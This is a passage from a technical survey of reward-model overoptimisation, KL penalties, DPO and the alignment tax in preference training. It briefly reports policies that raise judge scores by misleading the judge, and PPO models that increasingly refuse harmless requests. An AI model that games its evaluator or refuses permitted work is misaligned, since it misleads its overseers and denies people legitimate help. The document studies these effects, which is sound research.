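Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still select for a high gold score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, the expected gold gain would be half the proxy gain, however hard the search. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the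 answers it trained on but not of very long ones.

The same pattern appears with newer models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. Every policy trained against a judge that scored answers without first reasoning was eventually overoptimised. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Policies trained against some reasoning judges earned high gold scores, but by giving answers that misled the gold judge.

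### Why a KL penalty is not enough

The penalty $\beta$ in the RLHF objective is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no higher gold scores. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping training early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Since PPO moves the policy in small steps, even the runs without an explicit penalty were somewhat restrained.

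Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. A KL penalty alone prevented overoptimisation only at a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold score. They did better with five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, scoring each response by the lowest of the five rewards or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Combined with a KL penalty of only 0.01, either rule prevented overoptimisation with no notable loss. The plain average was less safe, because one proxy that badly overrates a response can still raise it.

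Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects the policy in theory depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless response once in a million samples, and the proxy overrates that response by 100,000 points. A policy that gives it once in a thousand samples can have a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.006 nats, but its average proxy reward rises by about 100. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the reference model.

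Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models and found reward distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Gold scores in the simulated-judge experiments fell instead, so at least one of these assumptions fails in practice. The most likely one is independence, which Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt.

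Best-of-N sampling is tuned through $N$ rather than a penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* chooses $N$ by calibrating once against samples of the true reward, or of an expensive judge used in its place. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses that look atypical, and in its tests the gain kept growing with $N$.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

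Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. Instead of using a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 rated the model's summary above the one in the dataset.

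Loosening the KL limit first raised win rates and then lowered them. With loose limits, the models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. Their best-of-N curve, a parabola in $d$, fitted about as well, so these results aren't evidence for the logarithmic form over that parabola.

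Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses that the reference model gives equally often, and the data might contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally likely, whatever the probability of the third. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore fits the data as well as one with 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, even though nobody judged the third response. In a toy version with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

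People labelled the training comparisons in this study, but GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could come from differences between GPT-4's judgments and theirs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reduces this uncertainty by scoring summaries with a gold reward model. It proposes a statistical correction to DPO that avoids overoptimisation when the KL limit is loose.

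### How much a given number of comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (here not the logistic function). A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability $p$. The learner sees $M$ comparisons, between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards and so earns $\mu$ on average. If the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from it, the expected gain in gold reward satisfies

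$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof establishes a separate limit for each term in the minimum. The limit from $K$ uses a general inequality: for any function $f$ and distributions $P$ and $Q$, $\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Let $Q$ describe the starting policy's choices and $P$ the trained policy's, and let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ any positive number. Because rewards are normal, the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

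$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, turns the right side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from the data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so the expected reward of those others stays at $\mu$. At best, a policy can pick the highest-reward response among the compared ones that suit the prompt, and there are on average at most $2pM$ of these. The expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds $\mu$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Neither argument requires accurate labels, so the ceiling also holds when annotators make random errors.

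Aouad and colleagues also prove that a learner can come close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses reveals their full ranking. When $K$ and the amount of relevant data are both large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. With noisy labels, the gain grows in the same way, but only after more comparisons. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger $K$ adds no further gain.

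The theorem does not explain why gold scores fall. Its proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. In this model, a good learner's gain therefore levels off, and any decline comes from the shortcomings of a real proxy.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any $N$. They did not train a policy, but they also reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential formula for the ideal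 RLHF policy and got much the same results.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve of the form $c_0 + c_1\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak scores. Growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and growth proportional to $M$ explained 57.1%. Across all the noiseless runs, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained between 97% and 99% of the variance. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%.

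These results are strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0% in the case just described, and it fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although the noiseless runs with larger proxies favoured the square root. The fit leaves $c_0$ and $c_1$ free, so it doesn't test the height of the ceiling. The search also stopped at $N = 8{,}192$, about 8 nats, well short of the 13 nats the formula would allow for 300,000 comparisons if $p = 1$.

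The experiment also differs from the theory in how the proxy gains its advantage. In the theory, the learner benefits only from responses that appeared in the comparisons. The experiment used new test prompts, so its proxies must have generalised from similar responses, which the theory's assumption of independent rewards rules out. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores weren't normally distributed either.

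### What the formula implies for a user with little data

The same calculation can be done for one person's comparisons. Aouad and colleagues did not study individual users and never used fewer than 600 comparisons, so the values in the table are inferred from an idealised model. They are the largest useful divergence, $\log(1+2pM)$, and the upper limit on the gain.

| Comparisons $M$ | Useful divergence, $p = 1$ | Ceiling, $p = 1$ | Ceiling, $p = 0.01$ |
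|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ | 0.6σ |
| 100 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ | 3.9σ |

If every comparison is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), ten comparisons allow half the gain that 100,000 allow. But a policy fitted to ten comparisons gains nothing from optimisation beyond about 3 nats, so using the 12 nats suited to a large shared dataset would only add risk. Relevance matters most when data are scarce. If a user's ten comparisons all concern emails and only one response in a hundred carries over to a new prompt, the ceiling falls to 0.6σ.

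Real users could do better or worse than this. If a user's ten choices consistently favour short answers, a learner can apply that pattern to every future answer and beat a ceiling derived for unrelated rewards. A personalised reward model has also learned from other users, so it only has to learn how this one differs. But the ceiling assumes ideal use of the data, whereas the proxies that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on fewer than 2,000 comparisons had learned almost nothing about the gold model's preferences. For a new user, the ceiling probably matters less than how well the system generalises from a handful of choices.

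### What a gold score does not measure

All the curves above measure how well the policy fits the intended preference, so a falling gold score shows a loss of preference fit rather than a loss of mathematical ability or knowledge. If the prompts included no translation, a policy could forget how to translate and its gold curve would look the same. The design also uses a single judge with one consistent set of preferences, so it can't show what happens to users whose tastes differ from the average.

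A gold score also doesn't measure truth. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the one the proxy ranked highest was about a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, above the 0.48 for the correct answer, "A sponge". Gao and colleagues name the gap between the labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used correct answers to school mathematics problems as the gold standard and found that accuracy fell under weaker judges. However, the policies were being trained on mathematics, so this result doesn't show a loss on tasks outside training.

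## Benchmark results before and after preference training

A test with known answers can show that a policy has lost the ability to translate, which a gold score can't. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues ran such tests in unusual detail for InstructGPT. They used the same public benchmarks to test GPT-3, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and two versions trained with reinforcement learning.

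### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues highlight losses on four tests. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The fourth test is French-to-English translation, using a 2015 competition set. SQuADv2 and DROP use an F1 score, which is higher when an answer contains the reference answer's words and lower when it adds others. Translation uses BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. "PPO" is RLHF as described earlier, and "PPO-ptx" adds training on pretraining text.

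| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples in prompt | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
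| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Although InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some benchmarks, labellers preferred it to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO also raised some benchmark scores. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%.

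Some of the losses appeared before preference training. Without examples in the prompt, most of the decline on DROP was already present in the supervised model, whereas most of the decline in translation appeared only with PPO. This division is approximate because the supervised model in the table was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while the PPO runs started from one trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

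*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later found the same kind of loss on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French translation. This loss, the alignment tax, grew as the policy's reward rose. The best trade-off in the paper came from averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF.

### Training on pretraining text at the same time

PPO-ptx adds the pretraining term introduced earlier, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(x)\big]$, to the RLHF objective. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and the weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$, to 0.02. For every response the policy wrote and the reward model scored, training also used eight passages from GPT-3's original training data. Each update added the gradient from the responses to the gradient from the passages, so the pretraining term opposed changes that raised the reward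 but made ordinary text harder to predict.

With examples in the prompt, this removed all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Labellers liked the resulting policies about as much as the plain PPO ones. The SQuADv2 and DROP results somewhat overstate the recovery, since Ouyang and colleagues used those two tests to study different values of $\gamma$. Translation is a fairer test, and the policy still scored about three points below GPT-3 on it.

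The extra pretraining term in PPO-ptx also undid some of the improvements. On TruthfulQA, the largest PPO model gave true and informative answers 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the largest PPO-ptx model. For the smallest models, the rates were 52% and 29%. Pretraining text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so training on more of it may have preserved them along with the reading skills.

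Raising the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy, worked less well than adding a pretraining term. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues increased $\beta$ up to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The reward fell sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still never fully recovered. Results were similar whether the penalty kept the policy close to its supervised starting point or to GPT-3. This is probably because the penalty is applied only on the training prompts, here about 31,000 customer requests, while the pretraining term covers a far wider range of text.

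Even with that term, the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when Ouyang and colleagues trained it for twice as long.

### Does a larger model lose less?

Weeks after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published nearly the opposite result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons of two replies. The crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply or, when trying to provoke harm, the more harmful one, which was then treated as the worse of the two. The researchers averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models scored lower after training, a decline the paper describes as severe "alignment taxes". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters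 scored higher than before when the prompt had no examples, and the same when it had some. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

These gains did not depend on mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, which Bai and colleagues attribute to better instruction following. They suggest that large models kept their abilities because forgetting tends to decrease with size, and they warn against extrapolating from experiments on small models.

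InstructGPT does not fit that pattern. The table shows how many points plain PPO lost relative to GPT-3, with examples in the prompt.

| Model size | SQuADv2 | DROP | HellaSwag | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 10.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| 6 billion | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| 175 billion | 17.8 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 13.4 |

The largest model's scores fell the most on all four tests. It also started with the highest scores, but this does not fully explain the drop, because its final SQuADv2 and translation scores were below those of the 6-billion-parameter PPO model.

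The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. The largest InstructGPT losses were on tasks where the model writes its own answer, while most of Anthropic's benchmarks are multiple choice. But both studies used HellaSwag, and large models' scores on it fell in one and rose in the other. OpenAI also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its largest policy, while Anthropic trained larger ones, and a policy can exploit a weak reward model more easily. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered.

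An earlier Anthropic experiment raises doubts that small models did worse because of forgetting. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers put a prompt before the test question asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On a set of evaluations run with code-trained models, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. A prompt changes no parameters, so the small models can't have forgotten anything. They may have been worse at answering questions in the role of an assistant.

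### Counting the questions lost and gained

An average score can hide changes in which questions a model answers correctly. If a model loses ten correct answers on a 100-question test and gains twelve others, its score rises by two points. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared about 30 pairs of models question by question on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted a question as lost if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and wrongly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

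Lucky guesses complicate the count. If accuracy is $a$ before training and $b$ after, and each question has $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance from the share of questions lost, $F$:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1},\; 0\right).$$

The fraction estimates how often a lucky guess before training was followed by a wrong answer after it. The same allowance applies to gains. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and nothing is gained, the raw loss is 10% and the corrected loss is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this case, which does not match its formula.)

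The table shows the lowest and highest corrected totals among the models at each stage, as percentages of all questions.

| Stage of training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
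| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Instruction tuning is the closest stage here to preference training. After it, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, got 8.2% of questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 11.0% right that it had previously missed. An average score would show only the net gain of about three points. Larger models generally lost fewer correct answers, with losses of 8.5% at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion. The changes also differed by subject. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.3% of mathematics questions and gained 19.3%, but it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% in the "culture" category. That category has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it provides little evidence about cultural knowledge.

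These figures can't show how much RLHF alone reduces general capability. Developers of the instruction-tuned models combined supervised fine-tuning with preference training, and Harmon and colleagues did not test the models between the two stages. Some of the mathematics gains also reflect a difference in testing. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics tests, the base models answered directly, while the tuned models reasoned first.

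The correction for chance is probably too small as well. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. If it retakes the test without any further training and guesses afresh, 7.5% of its answers will change from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 3%, so a model that forgot nothing would seem to have lost 4.5%. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, which reduces the error. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues suspect barely changed in training, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. But for a weaker model, a loss of several per cent may be mostly noise.

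### DPO and its strength setting

More recent experiments isolate preference training better, though on small models. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three open 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the same base model and lasted 200 steps of four comparisons. Pollanen used 14 fixed test items to measure how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one under each trained model.

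For Mistral 7B, the average margin on the three logic items was positive at $\beta$ values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at every other setting, including 0.009. Its arithmetic margin hardly changed. For Llama 2 7B, the runs that best separated preferred from rejected responses had the worst logic margins, with a correlation of −0.91.

Pollanen describes this as preference pressure damaging reasoning, treating a larger $\beta$ as more pressure. That is the reverse of the usual reading, found for instance in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), where $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO holds the policy near the reference model. The formula for the optimum supports the usual reading. If a share $p$ of people prefer one response to another, the DPO loss is lowest when

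$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, the policy has to shift the log-odds by 85 when $\beta = 0.01$ but by only 8.5 when $\beta = 0.1$. In a short run far from the optimum, a larger $\beta$ can instead speed up learning because it multiplies the initial gradient, but Pollanen's optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients and so cancels most of that effect. Pollanen suggests that the pull towards the reference model may dominate at high $\beta$. This again fits the usual reading, in which the high-$\beta$ runs that did badly at logic were the ones held most tightly to the reference model.

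The evidence for a sharp threshold is also weak. Mistral's positive logic margins were between 0.04 and 0.16, and at a nearby setting the margin's standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.13. Pollanen reports that training at $\beta = 0.02$ did damage that later training at 0.01 could not undo, but those runs had twice as many steps as the comparison runs, so the extra training alone could explain the difference. The tables compare settings with one another and not with the models before DPO, so they don't show whether DPO made logic worse. The most useful finding is that a good preference score doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

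In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared methods applied to the same starting model. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B on instructions, then applied PPO, DPO and two related methods: KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO, which needs no reference model. The table shows the percentage of answers that a larger Llama model judged at least as good as a reference answer, on two sets of prompts unlike the training data.

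| Model | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, multi-step instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Conciseness, multi-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62.0 | 75.8 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 63.4 | 82.7 | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 83.9 | 37.8 | 44.0 |
| ORPO | 64.2 | 77.1 | 53.0 | 57.4 |

None of these three methods lowered factuality, and DPO and KTO raised it considerably on multi-step instructions. The table omits PPO because the paper's results for it conflict. In one set, PPO is slightly less factual than the supervised model on both kinds of prompt, and in another it is more factual. The judge counted completeness as part of factuality, so DPO and KTO may have scored higher partly because their longer answers covered more. The judge agreed with human annotators on 78% of factuality judgements and 63% of conciseness judgements.

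Other recent cases suggest no loss of general capability. Malik and colleagues' DPO-trained model gained about six points on average across nine tasks. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) reports that applying DPO to 100,000 pairs of a Russian-language model's own responses preserved its broad general capabilities. This is a developer's summary of its own product, so it deserves less weight than a controlled comparison.

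### How format, length and refusals imitate lost ability

A before-and-after test measures a model's responses to one kind of prompt under one scoring rule. Preference training changes how a model writes, so its score can fall even if its ability stays the same.

One DROP question gives the age distribution of a city and asks which group had the second most people. The reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would get an F1 score of 0.4 instead of 1 if every word counts, because only three of its twelve words match. Ouyang and colleagues also cut each answer off at the first line break, so a model that wrote an introductory line before its answer would lose the answer.

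This probably explains much of the supervised model's drop on DROP. Without examples it scored 15.8 against GPT-3's 27.5, but with a few worked examples it scored 35.9 against 35.3. It could evidently still do the task when the prompt showed what an answer should look like. Even with examples, the PPO model remained 18 points behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 behind on translation. These gaps are more likely to reflect a real loss of capability, although a policy trained hard towards one style may keep to it even when the prompt shows another.

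Harmon and colleagues found similar problems when they read individual answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, and others gave a number when they were instructed to give an option's letter. Code-trained models seemed to forget far more when tested with a plain chat prompt than with worked examples. OpenMath2, a model trained on mathematics, went from right to wrong on 17.1% of mathematics questions and from wrong to right on only 6.9%. A format mismatch is a more likely cause than such a large loss of mathematical ability from mathematical training.

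Refusals can have the same effect. On TruthfulQA, the largest PPO model gave true and informative answers to 75% of questions. When the prompt also told it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, that share fell to 59%, while the share of true answers rose from 76% to 94%. The model itself was unchanged, but a scorer that gave no credit for declining to answer would have recorded a loss of 16 points. Preference training can also make a model decline more often without such an instruction. Janiak and colleagues kept their PPO model's KL divergence below 6 because the model increasingly refused harmless requests above that value.

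## Experiments comparing ways to preserve general capability

Training less on preferences often reduces the alignment tax but usually weakens preference fit too, so a useful remedy has to keep more capability at the same level of fit. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Yong Lin and colleagues tested most of the remedies then in use. They applied each one to the same model at several strengths and plotted capability against reward. The best results form a Pareto front, along which neither quantity can rise without the other falling.

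### Weight averaging against the alternatives

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, partly because its pretraining data is public and replay requires access to that data. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model was trained to imitate the chosen responses. Reading comprehension and translation declined throughout training, while common-sense accuracy rose and then fell.

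In the table, $\phi_0$ stands for the policy's parameters before RLHF and $\phi$ for its parameters during or after RLHF. A larger $\lambda$ makes a method more protective.

| Method | How it limits forgetting |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the policy from round 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| Weight penalty | Subtracts $\lambda\lVert\phi-\phi_0\rVert$ from the objective |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Allows each weight matrix to change only by the product of two thin matrices |
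| Distillation | Subtracts $\lambda\lVert\pi_\phi(x)-\pi_{\phi_0}(x)\rVert^2$, which penalises changes in the output |
| KL penalty | Subtracts the KL divergence from the starting policy, times a weight |
| Replay | Adds $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\phi]$ on a sample of the pretraining text |
| Weight averaging | Trains normally, then uses $(1-w)\phi_0+w\phi$ for some $w$ between 0 and 1 |

Every method recovered some capability but lost some reward. At a given reward, weight averaging kept more capability than nearly all the others. It also takes the least compute to tune, because one training run yields a policy for every value of $w$, while each new penalty strength needs another run.

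Translation scores ranged from about 5 to 30 BLEU and reading scores from about 11 to 18 F1, but common-sense accuracy stayed between roughly 54% and 55%, so a method's rank on the common-sense tests means little. The comparison with the KL penalty covers only PPO and reading comprehension. PPO training was also unstable. With a KL weight below 0.05, it collapsed before reaching its best reward.

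Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on translation and common sense. Lin and colleagues replayed at most 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, which was four times the amount of alignment data but only about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining set. (The paper gives both 0.03% and 0.01%, but neither fits its token counts.) They suggest that the sample was too small to include enough text relevant to some abilities. Ouyang and colleagues' PPO-ptx had also recovered more of the lost performance on SQuADv2 than on translation.

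### Why averaging helps, and how to do it by layer

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified classifier. Two models each rely on $n$ features of the input and have $n_o$ of them in common, and each feature is misleading with probability $p$. If both models solve the same task, averaging them raises accuracy from

$$F\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)\quad\text{to}\quad F\!\left((1-p)\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right),$$

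where $F$ is an increasing function. The last factor is 1.41 if the models share no features, 1.15 if they share half and 1 if they share all of them. Different features tend to fail on different inputs, so a model that uses more of them makes fewer mistakes. If the two tasks have no answers in common, averaging leaves the accuracy on each unchanged.

In this theory averaging never does harm, so it can't explain why averaging lowers reward in practice. An experiment on layers is more convincing. Answering a user and translating a sentence both rely on the words and simple patterns that a transformer's early layers represent, so by the theory averaging should help most in those layers. Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers and kept the RLHF weights in the rest. Reward and reading comprehension both improved, as they also did with policies trained by DPO and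 PPO.

Heterogeneous model averaging splits the layers into three blocks and gives each its own averaging ratio. It fixes the mean of the three ratios and searches for the combination that gives about 2,000 high-reward responses, written by the RLHF policy, the highest probability under the averaged model. The search uses no data from the tasks it is supposed to protect. With all three training algorithms, this worked better than using one ratio for every layer. Splitting the layers into six or nine blocks raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because a search with more free ratios can overfit the reward. An existing method that tunes a ratio for every layer on reading-comprehension data did poorly on common-sense tasks.

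To check larger models, Lin and colleagues averaged two public DPO-trained models, Zephyr-7B-β (based on Mistral 7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma (based on Google's Gemma), by layer with their supervised versions. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with its own.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
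| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight figures improved, but most of the gains are small and reported without error estimates. The table also leaves out the supervised models, so it doesn't show how far averaging reversed the original loss.

These runs used a mean ratio of 0.2, which Lin and colleagues recommend for reducing the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Their formula defines the ratio as the RLHF policy's share. In their plots, however, ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 earned nearly the full reward, so 0.2 was more likely the pre-RLHF model's share. Anyone following the recommendation would need to check which model the ratio refers to.

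### Merging at every training step

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) merged a preference-trained model with its supervised starting point by averaging their weights. The merged model's average benchmark score was higher than either parent's, but its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges open-ended answers, fell substantially. They argue that a single merge can only trade off the strengths of two finished models, whereas merging during training can produce a better policy.

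Their optimiser uses $\tau$, the change that supervised fine-tuning had made to the pretrained model. If an ordinary training step would change the parameters by $\Delta_t$, the main version of the optimiser instead computes

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + (1-\alpha)\,M(\Delta_t) + \alpha\,M(\tau),$$

where $M$ keeps each entry with probability $q$ and sets the rest to zero. Another version keeps only the largest entries and, where $\Delta_t$ and $\tau$ have opposite signs, uses the larger of the two. Lu and colleagues first tried to merge the complete models at each step, but training became unstable.

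Since $\tau$ is constant, the main version adds about $\alpha q T\tau$ over $T$ steps. This pushes the policy further in the direction of supervised fine-tuning as well as holding it back. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4. Across 12 benchmarks and the two judged tests, they report better overall results for this optimiser than for one-off merging or penalties on change.

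In ordinary DPO, a higher $\beta$ raised benchmark scores but lowered MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores. This result supports the usual interpretation of $\beta$ as a restraint and is evidence against Pollanen's.

### Recovering calibration

Accuracy is not the only thing that post-training can damage. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

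$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

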